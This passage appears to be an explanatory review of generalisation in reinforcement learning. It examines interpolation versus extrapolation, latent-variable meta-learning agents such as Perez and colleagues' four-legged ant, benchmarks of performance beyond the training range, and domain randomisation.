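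Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that the hull should be measured in the underlying variables. He trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, then compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer to eight, or even four, while preserving accuracy. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull.

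However, compression can itself move points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, where each corner lies outside the hull of the others, and none of the methods preserved this property. Bonnasse-Gahot used a different method and checked that the compressed numbers kept the information the classifier needed, but this does not make them the only correct description. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both accounts are probably right, and that most predictions are extrapolation when judged by the hull but close to interpolation on the manifold.

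Neither side's result is about strong generalisation. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the tests were essentially same-distribution. If "seen" means anything that training could have produced, every new point in the theorem's ball counts as seen, however small the sample. Balestriero and colleagues therefore show that the hull of a finite sample is a poor measure of what counts as seen, but not that networks do well outside the range that training could produce.

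Checking each factor against its own training range works much better in high dimensions, even when the ranges come from a finite sample. If N training tasks and one test task have independent, continuous factors from the same distribution, the chance that the test value of one factor lies between the smallest and largest training values is (N − 1)/(N + 1). With 1,000 training tasks and 100 factors, the chance that all 100 test values lie within their training ranges is (999/1001)^100, or about 82%.

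Bonnasse-Gahot found that a test image's distance to the nearest training image predicted correct classification more reliably than whether the image fell inside the hull. He could compare the two after compressing each layer to 16 numbers, which left about half of the test images inside the hull. Images just outside the hull but close to a training image were likely to be classified correctly, and errors were more common for images inside it but far from any training image. These were image classifiers, so the result may not carry over to policies, but it suggests that a yes-or-no label discards useful information.

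### What a paper needs to state

Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to state which evaluation protocol they use. For a claim of weak or strong generalisation, this means listing the factors, the scale or coordinates of each, and the training and test tasks. Ranges alone are not enough, because tasks that fill a square grid can have the same ranges as tasks along only two of its edges. In the compass example, it would be enough to write that the agent received the goal direction as a cosine and sine, trained at 0° to 270° in steps of 45°, and was tested at 315°. A reader could then work out whether the generalisation was weak or strong under any definition.

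The paper should also make clear whether each factor varied in training at all. Ord reserves "extrapolation" for points outside the convex hull of the training points but within the flat space they span, and calls anything outside that space "hyperpolation". If an agent trains at many levels of friction but only one level of gravity, a test at friction lower than any in training is extrapolation, and a test at lower gravity is hyperpolation. Both tests are beyond the training range, but the agent had a chance to learn only what friction does.

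Reporting the distance from each test task to the nearest training task would add information that the label lacks. Preferably, this distance would be measured in the quantity that determines the right behaviour, such as acceleration for the block. Researchers should also choose their description before they see the results. Otherwise they could present the same success at 315° as either weak or strong generalisation to suit the paper.

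## What did the experiment that named the two find?

Perez and colleagues tested both kinds of generalisation on one simulated robot, a four-legged "ant" that had to walk in a given direction with one leg disabled. Agents that inferred latent task variables outperformed PEARL, an established meta-reinforcement learning method, on both tests. Separate latent variables for the leg and the direction gave no advantage on new combinations of the two, although Perez and colleagues' reasoning implies that they should have. But the agent with separate variables scored best on a direction that was missing from training.

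### How the agent represents a task

Perez and colleagues call their setting a generalised hidden-parameter MDP, in which hidden parameters affect both transitions and rewards. For a robot arm, these parameters might include the mass of the payload, which affects how the arm moves, and the position of the goal, which affects only the reward. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025), a robotics paper, adopts this definition and adds that an agent that cannot observe the hidden parameters must maintain a belief, a probability distribution over their possible values.

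The ant learns to predict what its actions will do and plans with those predictions instead of using a trained policy. An ensemble of five neural networks takes the current state, an action and the latent task variable z, and predicts how the state will change. Smaller networks predict the reward. Each prediction is a probability distribution, and combining several networks makes overconfident errors less likely when data are scarce.

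Perez and colleagues compared two versions. In the joint version, one vector of eight numbers feeds both the dynamics networks and the reward networks. In the structured version, four numbers feed the dynamics networks and another four feed the reward networks, a split the researchers choose in advance. During training, tasks that share a setting also share the matching latent variable, so the researchers need to know which tasks have a setting in common, but not what each setting does.

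The agent doesn't know z, so it keeps a Gaussian distribution q(z) over the possible values. Training maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

E_{z∼q} [ Σₜ ( log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, z) + log p(rₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, z) ) ] − KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

The expectation is large when the networks, given values of z drawn from q, assign high probability to the state changes and rewards that occurred. The KL term measures how far q differs from the prior p(z), a standard normal distribution, so a more specific guess about the task helps only if it improves predictions enough to offset the larger KL term. In the structured version, the state term uses only the dynamics variable, the reward term uses only the reward variable, and each variable has its own KL term.

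During training, the agent adjusts both the networks and q. In a test task, it resets q to the prior, freezes the networks and adjusts only the eight numbers that define q, with 100 updates after every 10 steps.

The agent chooses actions by model predictive control. It samples 512 sequences of future actions, predicts the reward of each with values of z drawn from q, and keeps the best 10%. It then samples new sequences close to those and repeats the process. It executes only the first action of the final plan and then plans again from the new state, which limits the effect of wrong predictions further ahead.

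Perez and colleagues first checked the inference step on a cart that swings up a pole. When they moved the goal in the fourth episode, only the latent variable for the goal changed. The agent already had the correct equations of motion, so it only had to infer the values of the hidden parameters. In the ant task, the agent also had to learn the dynamics.

### Twenty-eight tasks and a missing direction

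Four legs and eight compass directions make 32 tasks. Perez and colleagues removed one direction, which left 28. They drew 12 of these for training, with every leg and every remaining direction included at least once, and used five of the other 16 for the weak test. The strong test used the missing direction, again with a disabled leg that the agent had to identify. They also trained an ant with four working legs on seven directions and tested it on the eighth.

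The training set was sparse, with 12 tasks spread over seven directions, so at least two directions must have occurred with only one disabled leg each. In training, the ant might have walked north only with its front left leg disabled, for example, and then had to walk north with a different leg disabled.

There were four baselines. A "specialist" used the same kind of ensemble and planner without latent variables and trained on one task at a time. A "generalist" was the same except that it trained on all the training tasks together. PEARL, which Rakelly and others introduced in 2019, infers a latent variable from experience but feeds it to a trained policy instead of a planner. It trained on the same tasks as the latent variable agents, while PEARL-40 trained on 40 of 100 possible tasks. Four legs and eight directions make only 32 tasks, so the 100 must belong to a larger family, which the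 paper does not describe.

Perez and colleagues used five random seeds and report averages with 95% bootstrapped confidence intervals, calculated by resampling the results. The scores appear only in charts, so readers can learn from the text which agent did better, but rarely by how much.

During training, both latent variable agents learned faster than the specialists. The generalist did worse than the specialists even though it had data from every task. Pooling the data helped only when the agent could represent which task it was in.

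### New combinations: no gain from separate variables

Three factors with ten values each make 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, but only 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 individual settings. According to Perez and colleagues, a joint latent space needs data from a substantial share of the 1,000 combinations, whereas a structured one, with separate variables, can generalise from the 30 settings.

On the five unseen combinations of leg and direction, both versions outperformed PEARL and PEARL-40 and did well from the first episode. There was no difference between the two versions, but Perez and colleagues suggest that the structured one will outperform the other when there are more factors.

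That may be right, because the argument applies only weakly to the ant. Seven directions and four legs make 11 settings and 28 combinations, a ratio of about 2.5, compared with 33 in the example. The 12 training tasks also gave the joint version data from 43% of the combinations.

The planner may also help explain the result. A disabled leg changes how the ant moves, while the direction changes only the reward, and even the joint version predicts movement and reward with separate networks. Every training task with a given leg disabled provides information about moving without that leg, whichever way the ant was supposed to go. For a new combination, the planner only has to find actions that score well under both predictions. The joint vector is large enough to encode both factors, and each set of networks could learn to ignore the part it doesn't need. Perez and colleagues did not test this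 explanation, but it would account for the result without implying that separate variables are useless elsewhere.

The counting argument also gives only a lower limit on what the agent has to learn, not an estimate of how much data it needs. Ten well-chosen tasks could include all 30 settings, but they would have the same flaw as training along the diagonal of the friction and load grid. And 30 settings would not be enough if the factors interact, for instance if a weak motor matters only on steep ground.

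Other researchers have nevertheless made similar arguments. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, keep separate change factors for observations, dynamics and rewards, and suggest that adaptation may be less efficient if one black-box context must represent every change. Their agent can also ignore irrelevant changes. In the video game Pong, for example, it would need to estimate how far the picture is rotated but not how noisy it is, because noise does not alter the best policy. *Decomposed Mutual Information Optimization for Generalized Context in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect that a context divided by factor needs fewer samples from different environments.

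### The missing direction

On the missing direction, both latent variable agents significantly outperformed the baselines. The structured version scored best, though Perez and colleagues do not call its lead over the joint version significant. They take the results as support for the idea that separate variables can improve generalisation "under some circumstances".

A plausible explanation is that when the direction is new but the disabled leg is familiar, the structured agent can revise its reward variable without changing its dynamics variable. The joint agent has to fit unfamiliar rewards with the same vector it uses to predict its own movements, so fitting the rewards better may make those predictions worse. This would also explain why separating the two variables mattered only here, since both settings were familiar in the weak test.

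It is doubtful whether this counts as strong generalisation. The missing direction has trained directions 45° away on both sides and, as the compass example showed, lies beyond the training range only if direction is described in certain ways. An ant that walked at full speed in a neighbouring trained direction would still collect cos 45°, or about 71%, of the reward for moving. In the abstract, Perez and colleagues more safely describe the result as generalisation to "novel rewards".

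An earlier experiment by the same team is a clearer test of values beyond the training range. In *Efficient transfer learning and online adaptation with latent variable models*, Perez, Petroski Such and Karaletsos (2018) tilted gravity for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, as if it were running up or down a hill. They trained the agents at −12°, −6°, 0°, 6° and 12° and tested them at four angles between these and at two beyond them, −15° and 15°. The agent with latent variables did better than a generalist without them when both had little training data. But it was not significantly better at the two extreme angles, though these were only 3° outside the training range.

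The inferred vectors for those two slopes lay outside the vectors for the training slopes, in the right order, so the inference step worked at least roughly beyond the training range. Either the networks could not make good use of the unfamiliar vectors or, as Perez and colleagues suggest, the generalist was a stronger baseline than they had expected.

### More training tasks for PEARL

PEARL-40 did better than PEARL on new combinations but slightly worse on the missing direction. This surprised Perez and colleagues, who suggest that the additional tasks help with similar tasks but bias the policy slightly against tasks that require extrapolation. If that is true in general, a researcher who improves weak generalisation by adding training tasks could make strong generalisation worse. It would also go against Kirk and colleagues, who expect more training tasks to help even if they cover the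 same range.

The evidence for such a trade-off is weak. The difference was small, it concerned one missing direction, and PEARL-40's tasks came from a family that the paper does not describe. If that family contained more than eight directions, some of PEARL-40's training directions could have been less than 45° from the missing one. The two agents may therefore have differed in which tasks they trained on as well as in how many.

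PEARL's lower scores are unlikely to result from a shortage of data, because it received about two million steps of experience, up to 15 times as much as the latent variable agents. But the comparison has other problems. The tuning favoured the latent variable agents, because Perez and colleagues tuned their own inference to maximise the average reward over the first three episodes but did not try to tune PEARL's for the first episode, although PEARL is designed to perform well only after one or two episodes. They also do not state whether they kept the test tasks out of this tuning.

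PEARL also has a latent variable, so its lower scores are not evidence against using one either. It differs from the other methods in how it infers the variable and in using a policy instead of a planner. Fu, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Performance Bounds for Model and Policy Transfer in Hidden-Parameter MDPs* that neither design is better in general. They prove limits on how much performance an agent can lose when it misjudges the hidden parameters.

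A planner's errors can build up along the predicted path. If a small difference in state is multiplied by K at each step, Fu and colleagues' limit on the prediction error after n steps is proportional to 1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹. Over ten steps, this sum is about 16 if K is 1.1 and 6.5 if K is 0.9. For an agent like PEARL, the loss depends more on how sharply the policy reacts to a misjudged parameter and how much a slightly different action matters. The planner's success with the ant may therefore not carry over to a robot whose movements are harder to predict.

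The small number of test tasks limits all these results. The five seeds show how much scores vary between training runs. It is unclear from the paper whether every seed used the same 12 training tasks and the same missing direction. If so, the intervals do not show how the agents would do on a different selection.

### Later experiments with separate and joint representations

No one seems to have repeated the ant experiment exactly, but *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) comes close. It also combined disabled legs with walking directions, though for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the reward function from an expert's behaviour. The ant had one, two or three working legs, which gives 14 patterns, and four walking directions. The method was trained on 44 of the 56 combinations and tested on the other 12. With separate encoders for legs and direction, it scored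 0.93 on the new combinations, on a scale where the expert scores 1. With a single encoder, it scored 0.27.

This looks like the advantage that Perez and colleagues predicted but did not find, and with 14 patterns there were more settings to keep apart. But two rival methods that received legs and direction as one joint context scored 0.88 and 0.89, so a joint representation is not a serious handicap in itself. The single encoder probably did so badly because the rest of Gui and colleagues' method depends on having two encoders.

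Gui and colleagues' agents also practised in the new task and received 20% of the states from one expert run there. On HalfCheetah, they scored 0.95 with 20% of the states, 0.53 with 10%, and 0.04 with none. Every rival method also failed when given none. Perez and colleagues' ant had no expert to copy, but it observed the rewards of the new task, which Gui and colleagues' agents did not.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning*, made a similar comparison for a four-legged robot that climbs stairs and crosses rough ground. They trained one policy with separate vectors for the terrain and the robot's properties, one with a single vector for both, and one with no such vector. In the last test below, the robot carried 5 to 6 kg, after training with at most 4 kg, and its joint motors responded more weakly than in any training task. The table gives successes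 in 2,000 simulated trials.

| Test | Separate vectors | Single vector | No vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest stairs from training | 1,892 | 1,905 | 1,580 |
| Terrain with unseen height variations | 281 | 149 | 205 |
| Heavier load and weaker motor response | 602 | 500 | 48 |

As with the ant, separate vectors made no real difference on familiar tasks and helped on unfamiliar ones. But even the best policy succeeded in only 14% of trials on the new terrain and 30% with the altered robot, compared with 95% on the training stairs. On the new terrain, a policy with a single vector did worse than one with none, which Kim and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

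Kim and colleagues also tested recombination directly, on a simpler problem. A network had to predict sine curves that differed in height, horizontal shift and vertical shift, with a separate vector for each factor. They then combined vectors from different curves to predict a curve that the network had no data from. This worked only if training had included practice with vectors inferred from different curves. The average error was 0.069 with such practice and 3.66 without it. Perez and colleagues' ant never had to combine latent variables from different tasks, because it inferred all of them afresh in each new task.

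## How much performance is lost outside the training range?

The loss depends heavily on the task. A standard agent may still balance a pole almost perfectly outside its training range, while one controlling a simulated runner may collect less than half its usual return. Most of the evidence comes from agents trained without a meta-learning objective.

### Fixed, random and extreme settings

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared six algorithms on six simulated control tasks. Four are classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and keeping a single pendulum upright (Pendulum). In the other two, a two-legged robot (HalfCheetah) and a one-legged robot (Hopper) must travel 20 metres. Each task has two or three adjustable physical parameters,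 such as the car's mass or the friction in the robot's joints.

Every task comes in three versions. Version D (deterministic) keeps all parameters at their default values. Version R (random) draws each parameter independently from a range around its default at the start of every episode. Version E (extreme) draws each parameter from two bands just outside that range. In Pendulum, for example, length and mass are both 1 in D and between 0.75 and 1.25 in R. In E, each is either between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E, so the size of the performance drop depends partly on that choice.

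Training on each version and testing on each gives nine pairings. In the pairing RE, for example, the agent trains on R and is tested on E. The score is the percentage of episodes in which the agent reaches a set goal, such as keeping the pole up for 195 of 200 steps. Agents trained for 15,000 episodes, and Packer and colleagues tuned each one only on the version it trained on. They then reduced the results to three numbers:

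- Default is the success rate for DD.
- Interpolation is the success rate for RR.
- Extrapolation is the geometric mean of DR, DE and RE, which is the cube root of their product.

The table gives the averages over the six tasks, in per cent.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL²-A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
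| RL²-PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

PPO and A2C are standard algorithms. EPOpt seeks robustness by learning only from the worst-scoring tenth of episodes after an initial phase. RL² is a meta-reinforcement learning method whose network carries its memory from one episode to the next. The RL² agents often failed to learn even the fixed task, so their low scores beyond the range are weak evidence about adaptation. EPOpt combined with A2C scored even lower, at 2, 8 and 2. Packer and colleagues conclude that standard algorithms trained on varied settings generalised better overall than the specialised methods.

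The averages combine very different tasks, as the results for PPO show.

| Task | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| MountainCar | 100 | 84 | 90 |
| Acrobot | 87 | 73 | 65 |
| HalfCheetah | 97 | 95 | 39 |
| Hopper | 86 | 40 | 10 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 32 | 0 |

Among the tasks that PPO could learn, Hopper had by far the lowest extrapolation score, while CartPole lost little. But most of Hopper's loss was a drop from 86% to 40% inside the training range, which the agent had practised on and failed to master, so this part is a training problem. HalfCheetah gives clearer evidence of poor extrapolation, because its agent handled the whole training range almost perfectly and still scored only 39% outside it. MountainCar's score was higher outside the training range than inside it. Packer and colleagues found that its extreme settings are mostly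 easy, with a strong push carrying the car up the hill in a few steps.

A2C's average extrapolation score is 15 points higher than PPO's, almost entirely because of Pendulum, where A2C scored 90% and PPO never learned the default version of the task. Over the other five tasks, PPO and A2C both average 58% and EPOpt-PPO averages 60%, so the benchmark gives little reason to think that any of the three extrapolates better than the others.

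### What the three numbers leave out

In the test that Packer and colleagues call interpolation, the agent is trained and tested on random draws from the same distribution, R. R includes every combination of the values in its ranges, so no new combinations are left to hold out. The benchmark therefore does not measure weak generalisation, and the drop from "interpolation" to "extrapolation" is not a comparison of weak with strong generalisation.

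Version E puts every parameter out of range at once. With two parameters, the test settings fill four squares at the corners of the training range, so no test combines an out-of-range length with an in-range mass. A failure in E could therefore come from one parameter or from several together. The bands also begin exactly where the training range ends, so a pendulum of length 0.74 counts as extreme, as does one of length 0.5.

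The biggest problem is the extrapolation score, because two of its three components, DR and DE, come from agents that trained on a single setting and had no chance to learn what any parameter does. Only RE measures the loss beyond a range that the agent trained on, and readers cannot recover it from the published score. HalfCheetah's 39% is consistent with any RE success rate from about 6% to 100%, since neither of the other two rates can exceed 100%. PPO's zero on Pendulum gives no information about RE, because the product of the three rates is zero if agents trained on D fail completely.

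### How performance changes with distance

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020) tested agents at two distances beyond a fixed training range in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For HalfCheetah, they multiplied the robot's mass and joint damping by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 in training. The moderate test used factors of 0.4, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.6, and the extreme test used 0.2, 0.3, 1.7 and 1.8. SlimHumanoid, a simulated walking figure, had similar ranges. In CartPole, they varied the pushing force and the pole's length. These are the average returns for plain PPO.

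| Task | Training range | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 199 | 188 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,043 | 808 | 574 |
| SlimHumanoid | 7,686 | 3,761 | 2,752 |

PPO again lost almost no return on CartPole. On HalfCheetah it kept 40% of its return at the moderate distance and 28% at the extreme one, and on SlimHumanoid it kept 49% and 36%. These percentages understate the loss on SlimHumanoid, because the reward includes 5 points for every step the humanoid is upright. A humanoid that did nothing but stay upright for all 1,000 steps would earn nearly 5,000 points, more than PPO averaged in either test.

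For both robots, most of the loss had already occurred at the moderate distance. Performance may drop sharply near the edge of the training range and then level off, but there were no tests between 1.25 and 1.5, so the results don't show where the drop began. The five HalfCheetah runs also varied so much that the difference between 808 and 574 may be noise. Some of the drop may also reflect the difficulty of running with a heavier body, which can't be ruled out without specialists for comparison.

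Lee and colleagues focused mainly on agents that plan with learned predictions, as Perez and colleagues' ant did. They added an encoder that infers a latent task variable from the last five or ten steps and passes it to the predictor. On HalfCheetah, an ensemble of predictors without the encoder scored 4,347 in training, 2,020 at the moderate distance and 1,422 at the extreme one. With the encoder, the same kind of ensemble scored 8,264, 7,087 and 4,662. At the moderate distance, it kept 86% of its training return, compared with 46% for the plain ensemble. When the researchers varied only the robot's mass, the plain ensemble's predictions quickly became unreliable outside the training range, while errors with the encoder stayed tolerable.

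The encoder did not stop the decline, though. On CartPole, the ensemble kept 76% of its return at the extreme distance with the encoder and 74% without it. Lee and colleagues also measured a single predictor's returns over many combinations of force and pole length, and these fell as the settings moved away from the training range, with or without the encoder.

Few experiments test the same agents on held-out values both inside and outside the training range. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) did this in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that infer the current setting from earlier steps of the episode. They scaled scores so that 0 is the score of an agent acting at random in a given test setting and 1 is that of an agent trained only on the default setting.

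The Pendulum agent trained on five lengths from 0.07 to 1.58. It matched the reference agent at held-out lengths within this range, scoring 1.01, but did no better than chance at lengths beyond it, scoring −0.03. However, the test lengths went up to 10, more than six times the longest in training. On CartPole, where the time between decisions varied, the agent scored 1.05 inside the training range and 1.09 beyond it. For an ant robot whose torso mass varied, the scores were 1.04 and 1.06. These two agents' scores did not drop beyond the training range, but their returns may have, because the scores are relative to the reference agent, which may also do worse in extreme settings.

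### Tests that mix new combinations with new values

*Adapting to Unseen Environments through Explicit Representation of Context* (Tutum and Miikkulainen, 2020) tests new combinations of factors and values beyond the training range at the same time. The agent plays a version of the video game Flappy Bird, steering a ball through gaps between pipes. Four parameters set the strength of the upward flap, the forward flap, gravity and drag. In training, only one parameter varied at a time, by up to 20% from its normal value. In the test, all four varied together, each by up to 75%.

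The experiment compared three kinds of network. A "skill" network reacts to the current observation, a "context" network has a memory of earlier steps, and a third design combines the two. An evolutionary algorithm, rather than the usual gradient-based training, adjusted the weights until each network passed at least 22 pipes per episode with almost no collisions. The combined network did clearly better than the other two in the test. In one episode with all four parameters beyond their training ranges, it passed all 21 pipes without hitting any, while the context network hit six and the skill network hit five. When only two parameters varied over the wide range, the combined network averaged 21 pipes, close to the 22 required to end training.

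This test is almost entirely about strong generalisation. It used ten evenly spaced values for each of the four parameters, giving 10,000 combinations. Only two of the ten values lie within the training range of 20% either side of normal, so just 2⁴ = 16 combinations have every parameter inside its range. Tutum and Miikkulainen could have scored those 16 separately to measure weak generalisation. The published results do not show how much of any loss came from unfamiliar values and how much from the way the parameters interact.

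A more recent test on racing cars is similarly ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* ranks about 500 cars in the game Gran Turismo 7 by how unusual their mass, dimensions, drive system and other properties are. Agents train on the most typical 80% of the cars and are tested on the rest. A car can be unusual because one property is extreme or because it combines ordinary properties in a rare way, so the held-out cars probably include both kinds of novelty.

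The losses were fairly small. An agent that observed neither the car's properties nor its own recent history completed a lap with 100% of the typical cars and 95% of the unusual ones on one track. On a second, much longer track, the figures were 96% and 82%, and on a third, both were 100%. The study also compares the agent's lap times with those of the game's built-in driver in the same car, which partly corrects for slow cars. When the agent finished a lap in an unusual car, it was only 1% to 3% slower on this measure than in typical cars. Nearly all of the loss on the first two tracks therefore came from unfinished laps, which are not counted in an average lap time over completed laps.

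Another agent in the study received the exact properties of each car. It completed almost every lap with typical cars, but on the third track it completed only 85% of laps with unusual cars, compared with 100% for the agent without this information. On the second track, the information helped. Information about the setting can evidently hurt performance when the values are unlike any the network has processed, as in the earlier example of the 20 kg block.

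### Does a wider training range help?

Domain randomisation, the standard way to widen training, aims to make strong generalisation unnecessary by including the target environment in the training range. The researcher chooses which simulator parameters to vary and a range for each, and every episode uses a new random draw. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes the hope that the real world will look to the policy like just another variation. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) says the method should work if the range includes the target's true physics.

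Zhao and Hospedales (2020), in *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation*, measured the effect of training-range width on simulated walking and running robots. They varied wind, gravity, friction, body mass and starting position, and set the width of all the ranges with a single number from 0 to 1. One robot's mass, for instance, varied by up to 10% either way at a width of 0.2 and by up to 25% at 0.5. They trained PPO agents at different widths and tested them all at 0.5.

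As the training range widened, the return in training fell steadily, because a single policy had to cope with increasingly varied bodies and conditions. The test return rose at first, as the training range came closer to covering the test settings, then dropped rapidly once the training width passed about 0.5. Beyond that width, the range already included the test settings, so widening it further only made training harder. Zhao and Hospedales also trained pairs of policies, each on its own variant of the task, with a penalty for acting differently from each other. The test return of these policies stayed stable up to much greater widths.

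None of this shows that wider training reduces the loss beyond the range. Suppose one robot trains with loads of 2 to 6 kg and another with loads of 2 to 8 kg. The second will probably do better at 7 kg, but that load is within its training range. A fairer comparison would test each robot 1 kg past its own limit, the first at 7 kg and the second at 9 kg, and measure each against a specialist for that load. Wider training would have improved strong generalisation if the second robot's shortfall were smaller, but would only have extended the range if the shortfalls were equal.

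Few studies make this comparison. Packer and colleagues had some of the necessary data, because DE and RE show how agents trained with no range and with a moderate range perform on the same extreme settings, but they published the two only as part of a combined score. Even separate scores would be hard to interpret, because R ends exactly where E begins, so any advantage of RE over DE could come from training closer to the test settings rather than from training on varied ones. Lee and colleagues found that a wider training range improved generalisation on CartPole for the predictor with an encoder, but not for the one without. This suggests that extra width is useful only if the agent can tell which setting it is in. However, a wider range also ends closer to the tests unless they move outwards too. Comparing PEARL with PEARL-40 gave weak evidence that more training tasks could even slightly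 harm performance on an unfamiliar direction.

Agents performed poorly when tested clearly outside a wide training range. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents on randomly chosen colours, then tested them on shades of grey from 0 to 1. No agent had seen a shade of 0.5 or below. A method that made agents respond more consistently to the trained colours improved performance within the training range, but agents did badly outside it with or without the method. The paper recommends making the range as large as possible, so that it includes the eventual target.

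Later methods automate that advice. *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022) uses automatic domain randomisation. This method starts with very little variation, tests the policy at the current limits of each parameter and gradually widens those limits depending on how well the policy does. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) spreads the training settings as widely as possible while the policy still succeeds at a chosen rate. On a task with a cart on a tilting plane, its policies learned to handle every angle at which success was physically possible. Only unsolvable angles were left outside the training range, so strong generalisation no longer matters for the angle. Fixed test ranges can also include unsolvable values, as in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019).

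The width of the training range also changes what the agent learns to do. Packer and colleagues noticed that HalfCheetah agents trained on R or E leaned forward and tended to take shorter, stiffer strides than those trained on D. This gait was slower but made falls less likely. An agent that cannot tell which body it has may need a compromise like this, giving up some speed in ordinary settings to be safer in unusual ones.

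Agents trained on the test conditions do not always perform best in them. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, added random noise to the rules of simple versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, so that an action sometimes had an abnormal outcome. In several cases, agents trained without noise did better in the noisy game than agents trained with it. This tended to happen when both had explored similar situations. The agents trained without noise did worse when they had missed situations that the others had explored. Most of the agents were small and stored a separate value for each state and action, so the effect may not carry over to large neural networks.

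### Does more variety help?

Researchers can also add variety by training on more tasks within the same range. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, tested this with an agent that moves around a 5 × 5 grid to reach a goal. In the test, the goal was always on a square where no training task had placed it. Increasing the number of training tasks from one to 16 raised the success rate only from 18% to 28% when the input was an ordinary map, but from 35% to 90% when the map was always centred on the agent.

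The centred map makes similar situations look alike, so learning not to walk into a wall in one place carries over to others. Variety helped much more when the agent could reuse what it learned. But adding tasks also changed the kind of test. After a single training task, a new goal is almost always in a row or column where the agent has never seen a goal. After 16, nearly every row and column has contained a goal, so a new goal is usually a new combination of a familiar row and a familiar column. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the test changing from one of strong generalisation to one of weak generalisation.

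Automatically generated tasks raise the same question on a much larger scale. DeepMind's XLand project, whose main results date from 2021 and 2023, trained agents on generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world and tested them on tasks that people had designed. The 2023 agent, AdA, was built to adapt to new tasks by trial and error. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to two-dimensional physics. Its generator combines circles, polygons, joints and thrusters into tens of millions of different puzzles. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, but the puzzle may involve a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that has to jump a gap.

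In Kinetix, Matthews and colleagues trained agents for five billion steps, concentrating on puzzles that the agents solved only some of the time. They then tested the agents on 74 hand-designed levels. The agents solved most levels with few parts at the first attempt, but they solved fewer of the levels with more parts, and their progress on the largest was slow and uneven. The range of levels solved is impressive, but the generator could have produced every test level, so none is out-of-distribution. A random draw would hardly ever produce a working copy of HalfCheetah, but its parts and their properties are all within the generator's limits. Kinetix therefore shows that a training range can be made very broad, but it doesn't measure performance outside that range.

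One of its experiments comes closer to a test beyond the training range. An agent that had trained only on medium-sized levels practised on large ones, which contain more parts. Despite its varied training, it could not solve the hard versions of the hopping and walking robots at first. After practice it completed them competently, while agents that started from scratch could not do so consistently. The earlier training made these new tasks much easier to learn, but it slowed learning on one other level.

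Even the broadest task generators cannot produce every kind of task. Matthews and colleagues doubt that XLand could represent some of the levels they test on, because its tasks all involve similar agents moving through similar worlds. OmniRL, a system that *ICR-RL* (2025) describes, trains a transformer on a huge number of worlds with random transitions and rewards, so the transformer cannot rely on fixed physics. But these worlds all have discrete states and actions, and according to *ICR-RL* the system cannot operate in continuous worlds. Training on more of these random worlds would therefore not prepare it to control a robot arm, whose positions and forces are continuous.

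## Does learning to adapt help beyond the training range?

Learning to adapt can help beyond the training range, but the agent learns this skill from the limited set of training tasks, so the skill can also fail on unfamiliar ones. Standard meta-reinforcement learning methods often do much worse outside the training range. The best results come from agents that also practise on imagined tasks, some of which may lie outside that range.

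### How the main methods adapt

MAML, which Finn and others introduced in 2017, adapts by continuing to train. It searches for starting weights θ from which a few steps of ordinary reinforcement learning produce a good policy. On a new task, the agent starts with φ₀ = θ, collects some experience and updates its weights by

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + η∇J(φₜ)

where J is the expected return on that task and η is the step size. During meta-training, an outer loop runs these updates on many tasks and adjusts θ to raise the return that follows them.

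RL² (2016) keeps its weights fixed on a new task. Its recurrent network takes in each state, action and reward, and the policy chooses actions based on the network's memory, so the agent can explore in one episode and use what it found in a later one.

VariBAD, like PEARL, infers a latent task variable for the policy to use. PEARL starts with a random value for the variable, acts for an episode as if that value were correct, and then uses the experience to choose a better one. VariBAD instead updates a probability distribution over the variable at every step and passes this distribution to the policy, which can therefore learn to explore when the task is still uncertain.

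### Where adaptation can break

An agent can fail on an unfamiliar task because it explores the wrong places, misinterprets what it finds, or interprets it correctly but cannot act on it. *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (Lee and Chung, 2021) illustrates all three with a hidden goal on a 7 × 7 grid. The goal was on one of 18 squares in training and on one of 27 other squares in the test. The test squares lay between an inner and an outer group of training squares. The agents had several episodes to find the goal, and two were enough to visit the whole grid.

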